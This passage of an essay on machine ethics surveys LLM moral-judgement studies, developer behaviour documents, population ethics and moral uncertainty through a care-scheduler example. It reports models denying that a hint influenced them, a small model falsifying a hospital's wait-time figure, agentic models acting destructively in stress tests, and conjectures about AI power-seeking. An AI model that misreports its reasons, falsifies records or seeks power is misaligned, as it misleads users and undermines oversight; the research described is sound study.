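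In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. GPT-4o never answered yes, however Himmelreich phrased the question. GPT-4o-mini almost never answered that the user should push, but 92% of the time it answered that pushing was permissible. Those answers could be consistent, because an act can be permissible without being what you ought to do. But they may not reflect that distinction, because in the lever case GPT-4o-mini kept answering yes even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant.

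Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, studied newer models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025. The models had to choose which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten members, and the groups differed in a trait such as age, wealth or nationality. The researchers then added a hint in favour of one group, for example that the user would prefer to save it. On average, a hint changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, while repeating the test changed it by about one point.

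The hint sometimes had the opposite effect. DeepSeek usually saved six old people rather than five young ones, but when a hint favoured the old, it saved the young six times out of eight. About 18% of the significant shifts went against the hint, rising to 75% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. When the researchers asked about these cases afterwards, the models usually mentioned the hint but denied that it had affected them. A service therefore can't rely on asking a model what influenced its decision.

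Letting the models reason first made them less sensitive to emotional appeals and users' wishes, but more sensitive to examples of earlier choices in which the smaller group was saved. An AI scheduler given last month's timetables might copy their priorities in the same way when it writes a new one.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the moral judgements of 13 open-weight models differed substantially across six languages. Similarly, people often give more utilitarian answers when using a foreign language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) argues that most such tests of models cannot separate the effect of the question's language from the effect of the language the model reasons in.

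More recent models agree with each other most of the time. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 cases to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the first half of 2026. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same verdict in 79 cases. In the other 21, reasoning raised the number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, on average. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, because Madur chose those cases for their initial disagreement and a second round of answers would likely show more agreement anyway. Over all 100 cases, agreement hardly changed.

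Madur also asked the models which ethical theory they were applying. At least three-quarters of the time, they named utilitarianism or deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. With reasoning on, every model changed the theory it named more often than its verdict. Claude, for instance, changed its theory in 9% of cases and its verdict in 1%. The theory a model names is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

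*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models tend to give answers closer to people's in the Moral Machine's dilemmas about car crashes. This isn't clearly good, because German law forbids a car to act on some of those human preferences.

### Do models act on their judgements?

A model can give a reasonable verdict on a dilemma and then do something else when given a task. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 about their values with a standard questionnaire, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations from Reddit. The correlation between the values the models stated and the values behind their choices was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for the 47 people who did both tests, so people aren't much more consistent.

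The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair, while people's choices varied greatly. Someone with unusual priorities may therefore get much the same advice from all ten models, and it won't reflect those priorities.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes a little closer to testing how models act, rather than which option they choose in a test, with 248 scenarios that give the model an incentive to do wrong. In one, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. If she records 29, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. As an observer, the small model OLMo-3-7B (2025) judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

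OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in one in five of the screened scenarios, and did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the temptation. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) also acted against its own judgement. Tulu 3 (2024), which the research institute Ai2 built from the same original Llama model, showed no detectable gap between judgement and action, so the training that developers add at the end seems to affect this behaviour. All three models are small and could answer only by picking from a list.

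Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 closer to their own judgements. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't there, and reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to obey the rule in those cases too. A model that becomes more careful in this way will therefore protect the third resident only if the care service's rules already protect that resident.

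There is less systematic evidence about larger models that act on their own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply in such systems. In stress tests, models that did well on moral questions sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others pressured them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) looks for a similar gap in health care by comparing models' judgements about patients' responsibility for an illness with the models' decisions about who gets treatment.

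### What developers ask for

Developers publish and occasionally revise documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mostly on Claude's judgement. It compares Claude to a building contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. When a request could harm a third party, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented. Claude should weigh this against the benefits of helping, including those to society, because Anthropic does not regard refusing as automatically safe.

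The constitution treats the number of people affected as one consideration among several and mentions the veil of ignorance as a useful way to think, but it does not adopt any of the three families of theory. Claude is also meant to imagine the same message coming from a thousand different users and choose the best policy for all of them. If even one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to do something terrible, Claude may have to withhold it from everyone.

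Claude has a few absolute limits. For example, it must never help anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society, or produce sexual material involving children. These limits work like Nozick's side constraints, so Claude may not break one now even to avoid breaking one later.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on who has the authority to give instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company using the model, then the user's. Third parties are protected mainly by OpenAI's rules, which neither companies nor users can override. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but the Model Spec instructs the model not to pursue that aim on its own initiative. A model that found a way to help thousands of people at one person's expense would therefore not be allowed to act on it unasked. The Model Spec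 also sets absolute prohibitions, including on helping with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance.

The tests above weren't designed to check whether models follow these documents, but some results are hard to reconcile with them. Under the Model Spec, models should treat similar cases consistently and must not discriminate based on protected traits. In Blandfort and colleagues' experiment, a hint could change whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to save the Americans or the Nigerians. However, the instructions allowed it to answer only "A" or "B", so it couldn't object to the question.

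Neither document gives a care service much help in choosing between the three timetables. The absolute limits concern catastrophes and grave crimes, so they don't rule out leaving one resident indoors all week. Anthropic's list of considerations could support Timetable B or C, depending on how much weight Claude gave to the third resident's vulnerability. Under the Model Spec, the model would largely follow the service's instructions. If the service wants to guarantee the third resident an outing, it should say so explicitly and then check the timetables.

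## Whose well-being counts, and who should choose the framework?

The numbers in the three timetables cover the residents but not the carers. If Timetable A's split shifts lower the carers' combined welfare by two points, and B and C don't affect it, A's total falls from 21 to 19 and a scheduler that maximises the sum switches to B. So the decision about who counts can matter as much as the formula. Carers are an easy case because nobody doubts that they have welfare, but animals, AI systems and people who don't exist yet are harder.

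### Future people, animals and AI systems

Most utilitarians count future people the same as people alive today, because adding up welfare gives no reason to care when somebody was born. Discounting at 3% a year would make a gain a century from now count for about a nineteenth of the same gain today.

A harder problem is that our choices affect who will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) describes two women. The first is pregnant and can take a treatment that will prevent her child from having a permanent disability. The second isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the disability, but if she waits a few months, her child won't. Waiting seems as clearly right as taking the treatment, but it doesn't benefit the child she would have had now, because a different child will be born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

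A utilitarian can say that waiting is better because the later child would have more welfare. A supporter of the capability approach can say that whoever is born should reach every threshold, but the thresholds don't determine how many people there should be. Contractualists have more trouble, since a child can hardly object to a principle without which he would never have existed. Rahul Kumar replies, roughly, in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) that parents owe certain things to their child, whoever that turns out to be. Rawls stipulated that the parties to his social contract don't know which generation they belong to, so that they would agree to save something for later ones.

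Utilitarians have counted animals since Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters is whether a being can suffer. This requires them to compare welfare across species, which no one knows how to do to within a factor of ten. If leaving a cage is worth 0.01 points to a hen on the human scale, freeing 1,000 hens is worth ten points, as much as the first resident's whole score under Timetable A. At 0.001 points per hen, freeing them is worth one point.

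Nussbaum, in *Justice for Animals* (2023), extends her approach to sentient animals, which she thinks should be able to live the life characteristic of their kind. These lives can conflict, since a fox's involves killing hens. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but that his theory of justice didn't cover them. The philosopher Mark Rowlands would have the veil of ignorance also hide the parties' species from them. But if the parties thought they were equally likely to be any animal, they might care about little except the most numerous species.

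It is much less clear that any AI system has welfare. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, note that some researchers think near-future systems may have moral status, and ask what would follow if they did. They approach well-being through Aristotle's ethics, and their results suggest that the beliefs and dispositions that would be good for an AI agent also make it more of a threat to humanity. Training it to defer to human authorities reduces that threat, but makes it easier for a user to get it to behave unsafely in other ways. Protecting an AI system's well-being might therefore put people at greater risk, though the results don't show that any system has well-being to protect.

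Copying software minds would be a problem for anyone who adds up welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that such minds could multiply very quickly and might get far more welfare than people do from the same resources. If each copy of a program had 0.01 points of welfare, a company could add 10,000 points to the total by starting a million copies. A capability theorist would have to decide which freedoms matter to something without a body. Under bargaining theories, oddly, an AI system that can make and keep agreements could qualify as a party even if it feels nothing, while a hen in pain could not.

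### When the number of people changes

With a fixed number of people, the option with the highest total welfare also has the highest average. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, by Greaves and Ord, gives an example where the number of people varies and the option with the highest total does not have the highest average.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
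| Small | 4 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Large | 16 | 25 | 400 | 25 |

The Total View ranks the large population higher, and the Average View ranks the small one higher.

The Total View implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100, their total is a trillion. Just over ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.1 each would have a higher total.

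The Average View avoids this but has stranger results. Suppose 100 people have a welfare of 50 each. Adding 100 people at 10, whose lives are worth living, lowers the average to 30. Adding one person at −100, in torment, instead lowers it only to about 48.5. According to the Average View, it would be better to add the person in torment.

A compromise is to subtract a critical level from each person's welfare before summing. With a critical level of 20, the small population scores 4 × 30 = 120 and the large one 16 × 5 = 80, so the small one ranks higher. But adding 16 people at 10 would lower the score by 160, while adding one person at −100 would lower it by only 120. This view therefore also ranks adding one tormented life above adding 16 worthwhile ones.

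The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid even without a formula. Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 100. Adding ten more at 40 seems better, because it harms nobody and gives ten people lives worth living. Having all twenty at 75 instead seems better again, because the total and the average are higher and there is no inequality. If both steps are improvements, twenty people at 75 are better than ten at 100, and we can repeat the steps until we favor a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.

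Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a stronger result. He showed that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions, which are roughly:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for one person being slightly worse off.
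- Rather than one person at a high level and many at a lower one, it is at least as good for all of them to be just below the high level, provided there are enough people.
- There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with good lives.
- There is some number of excellent lives that would be at least as good to add as a certain number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones.

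The Total View violates the last condition. If we add ten billion people at −100 to the larger population in the earlier example, that population will still have a higher total than ten billion people at 100, as long as it also has more than twenty trillion people at 0.1. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The Average View violates the fourth condition.

Knutsson rejects the second condition because he thinks it would be immoral to make someone's life bad so that people with good lives could have even better ones. Others question the proof's assumption that a series of small steps can connect any two levels of welfare. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, discusses a choice between living as the composer Haydn and living as a contented oyster for as long as you like. Each extra day improves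 the oyster's life a little, but many people think no number of days could make it as good as Haydn's. If they are right, we can meet all five conditions by ranking populations first by goods such as love and autonomy, and using simple pleasures only to break ties. But Thornley proves that the impossibility returns when we rank risky options instead of certain ones. This version is the relevant one for an AI system, which can rarely predict exactly what its choices will lead to.

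Twenty-nine philosophers and economists agree in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They disagree about why. Some think our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, and others think we imagine lives barely worth living as worse than they are. Different theories may also recommend the same thing in practice. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2020) that this may be true of climate policy.

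### Should an AI have a single utility function?

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) concludes from results like these that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome, because any such objective must violate at least one principle that most of us find compelling. A reward function learned from people's feedback has the same problem, since it also ranks every outcome.

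Eckersley suggests two alternatives. The first is a partial ordering, which lets the system treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. Impossibility proofs of this kind usually describe a cycle in which the principles require each outcome to be at least as good as the next, and the last to be at least as good as the first, with at least one outcome strictly better than the one after it. Eckersley proves that the system must leave at least two of these comparisons open, because if it left only one open, the others would together settle it in a way that contradicts the principles.

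The second alternative is for the system to assign probabilities to different rankings. Suppose four comparisons can't all be right. Every ranking gets at least one wrong, so their probabilities of error add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. In general, with n comparisons, at least one has a 1/n or greater chance of being wrong. When a proof needs a thousand small steps, this guarantees only that at least one step has a 0.1% or greater chance of error.

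A system with probabilities can choose the option most likely to be best if it is ahead by some margin, and ask a person otherwise. Choosing is harder for a system with a partial ordering. Suppose the scheduler can't compare Timetable B with either Timetable C or a poorer version of C in which the second resident loses a visit. It might switch from C to B, and then from B to the poorer C, ending up with a timetable clearly worse than the one it started with. To prevent this, the scheduler could keep a record of the options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system can behave sensibly without a utility function that covers everything.

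The theorems may not support Eckersley's conclusion. Arrhenius doesn't assume that every pair of populations can be compared, so a system that leaves some comparisons open still fails to meet his conditions. It only gives no answer instead of a wrong one, though that may be an improvement if it then asks somebody. When the number of people is fixed, the sum of well-being meets the three of Arrhenius's conditions that still apply. A care scheduler doesn't affect who is born, so his theorem is no objection to giving it a fixed formula. Eckersley's argument is more convincing for systems that allocate fertility treatment. He also expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and knowledge.

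He also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain of its objective won't unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. The second seems doubtful because money, computing power and control are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system could seek them without knowing which goal is right.

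### Is a group's good more than its members' good?

All the views so far treat the good of a group as depending on how its members' lives go. *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), by the philosopher Charles Taylor, argues that this leaves out some of the goods people share. No resident could have built a town's dam alone, but its benefit consists of separate benefits to each household. A shared language or a culture of treating one another as equals, however, makes certain experiences and relationships possible and gives them their meaning, so Taylor thinks we can't break down its value into amounts that belong to individuals.

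Suppose the three residents have lunch together every Friday. The scheduler calculates that each of them would gain slightly from a private visit at that time, as long as the other two were still there for lunch the following week. It books all three visits, and after a month the lunches have stopped.

Ubuntu, a tradition of thought from southern Africa, puts relationships like these at the centre of ethics. In a well-known saying, a person is a person through other persons. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu described social harmony as the greatest good. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz developed the idea into a theory in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007). On his account, right actions promote harmony, in which people share a way of life and care about one another's good. A scheduler based on this theory would try to keep the Friday lunch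 even if private visits scored slightly higher. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) applies Ubuntu to AI and traces many of its harms to a picture of people as separate, rational individuals.

African philosophers disagree about how much priority the community should have over the individual. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that people become full persons only through their community. Kwame Gyekye replied in *Tradition and Modernity* (1997) that people can also judge their community's values and reject them, so individual rights deserve equal standing with the community's claims.

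Confucian thinkers pay more attention to particular roles. In *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), Roger Ames describes people as made up of their relationships, so that someone is a daughter, a neighbour and a teacher rather than an individual who happens to have those ties. The ancient philosopher Mencius objected to the rival doctrine of caring for everyone impartially because it denied the special place of one's father, and he would have objected to the utilitarian sum for the same reason. Confucians also value harmony, which depends on difference. Chenyang Li, in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), draws on an old comparison with soup, which needs different ingredients that balance each other. Critics worry that role-based duties can trap people, such as a daughter whose family expects her to do all the caring. Joseph Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), accepts rights as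 a fallback when relationships break down.

Individualists reply that a community's interest is nothing more than its members' interests, as Bentham argued in 1789. If the Friday lunch is good, that is because the residents enjoy it or because company is part of a good life for each of them. On this view, the scheduler erred by assessing the residents one at a time. If it had compared whole timetables, losing the lunch would have lowered all three scores. Chandran Kukathas adds in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that groups change and have internal conflicts, so those who speak for a group's good may be speaking for its most powerful members.

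For a designer, the individualist reply seems mostly right, provided the welfare scores include relationships. It would fail if the loss of a language could be bad even when it made no one's life worse. People disagree about whether it could, but designing a scheduler is unlikely to require an answer.

### Acting on several theories at once

A designer who can't decide between the theories still has to program something. The simplest approach is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. Greaves and Ord object that if this theory has only a 10% chance of being true, the designer may choose an option that is 90% likely to be much worse than another.

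In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by our credence in each (how likely we think it is to be right). In one of their cases, a doctor called Susan can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them, but she isn't sure how much the chimpanzee matters. Giving it all to either patient has a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being deeply wrong, while splitting it is certain to be slightly wrong. If a right choice scores 0, a slight wrong −1 and a deep wrong −10, splitting has an expected score of −1 and each alternative −5. Susan should therefore split the drug, even though she knows that one of the other options would be better.

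In 2009 Bostrom described another method, the moral parliament, which he was developing with Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

The next table applies both methods to the three timetables. The last view holds that failing the worst-off resident is a very serious wrong.

| View | Credence | Timetable A | Timetable B | Timetable C |
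|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate welfare | 40% | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Capabilities | 50% | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Strict priority for the worst off | 10% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | – | 8.4 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects C. In a parliament of 100 delegates, B would beat A by 60 votes to 40 and C by 90 to 10, so B would win if each delegate voted for the option they preferred. The ten delegates who favour C could try to bargain, for example by offering to support the others on next month's budget.

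The result for expected choiceworthiness depends on how we put all three views on one scale, and the right way to do that isn't obvious. If the numbers in the third row were half as large, B would win by 15.5 to 15.2. The third view doesn't determine which numbers to use, because halving them all changes neither its ranking nor the relative size of the gaps. Greaves and Ord illustrate the same problem with their two populations. If we give the Total and Average Views equal credence and use the numbers in the table, the large population is better by 87.5, but the small one is better if we multiply the Average View's numbers by a million.

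One solution is to look for cases where two theories agree. For example, helping someone who exists today is good under both the Total View and a theory that counts only people now alive, so we can set the value of that help to be equal in both. Another is to rescale every theory's numbers to run from 0 to 1, as one could with the residents' welfare. In the table this gives A 0.40, B 0.82 and C 0.52, so B scores highest. But rescaling removes any difference between the theories in how much is at stake, and capturing that difference was the reason for averaging.

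Even with a common scale, a very unlikely theory can determine the outcome if its stakes are high enough. Suppose our credence in the third view fell to 0.1% and we gave the rest to the capability view, but the gap between B and C on the third view grew from 30 points to 3,000. C would still win. Greaves and Ord show that large populations can systematically produce this effect. With 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View, 108 people at 25 beat four people at 50. As the numbers grow, the Total View or a similar view with a critical level determines the choice, however unlikely we think it is. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see this as a reason to reject the method.

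A parliament limits this effect, since unlikely theories have few delegates. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a version based on Nash's bargaining rule. They found it somewhat less vulnerable to unlikely theories with high stakes, but tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better overall. A designer would also have to choose the voting rule and what happens if talks fail, and both choices can affect the result. Eckersley thinks a parliament still has to trade one theory's goals against another's, so it doesn't escape the impossibility theorems.

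### Who gets to choose?

Someone also has to choose the credences. Whoever sets the credences, weights, floors, baselines or lists in any of these frameworks has power over everyone the system affects. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, leave the weights and floors to a "social planner".

The democratic answer is that the people who live with a decision should have an equal say in it. They know things about their own lives that a developer doesn't, and if they disagree about values, giving each person an equal vote treats none of them as inferior. Voting also lets them remove a framework that turns out badly.

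People can exaggerate their preferences when they vote on weights. Suppose one resident prefers the morning outing by 2 points and another prefers the afternoon by 3. A scheduler that adds up their reports would choose the afternoon, so the first resident has a reason to report 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people can't gain by lying if the system follows a randomly chosen participant's preferences or holds a separate majority vote on each decision. Both methods remove the incentive to lie, but using them loses some welfare because they ignore how strongly people feel.

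The main objection to democratic choice is that some of those affected can't vote. Future people, animals and residents with advanced dementia need somebody to represent them, and the voters would choose the representative. A majority can also vote for a rule that leaves one person indoors all week. A constitution can forbid such a rule, but then the people who wrote it have chosen part of the framework.

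The case for letting experts choose is that these choices are difficult and their effects are easy to misjudge. Few people could say what happens when γ rises from 1 to 3. A small committee can also keep a system consistent and correct it quickly. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent government, which uninformed voters may not provide. Developers also have to choose some default before anyone else can comment on it.

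David Estlund gives the standard objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing more about ethics or software doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others, especially when experts disagree and developers have money at stake. Eckersley thinks there is so little agreement in population ethics that it would be irresponsible for a designer to simply adopt one of the competing principles.

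It may help to have experts explain what each rule would do and let the residents choose among the rules. For example, the experts could explain that any γ between about 0.2 and 2.4 leads to Timetable B. The residents wouldn't need to understand the formula, though whoever writes the explanation could still influence the vote.

The remaining option is to let many AI systems follow different frameworks, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. One advantage is that a mistake in any one framework affects fewer people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick made a similar case for letting people who want different ways of life join communities that live that way.

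This is difficult, again, because the three residents share the same few carers. The first two would sign up with a service that maximises the sum, and the third with one that helps the worst off. The service with more money would probably get the carers, and the third resident would be no better off for choosing her own framework. Someone would have to set rules for how the services compete for carers, and the residents would disagree about those rules for the same reasons they disagreed about the timetables.
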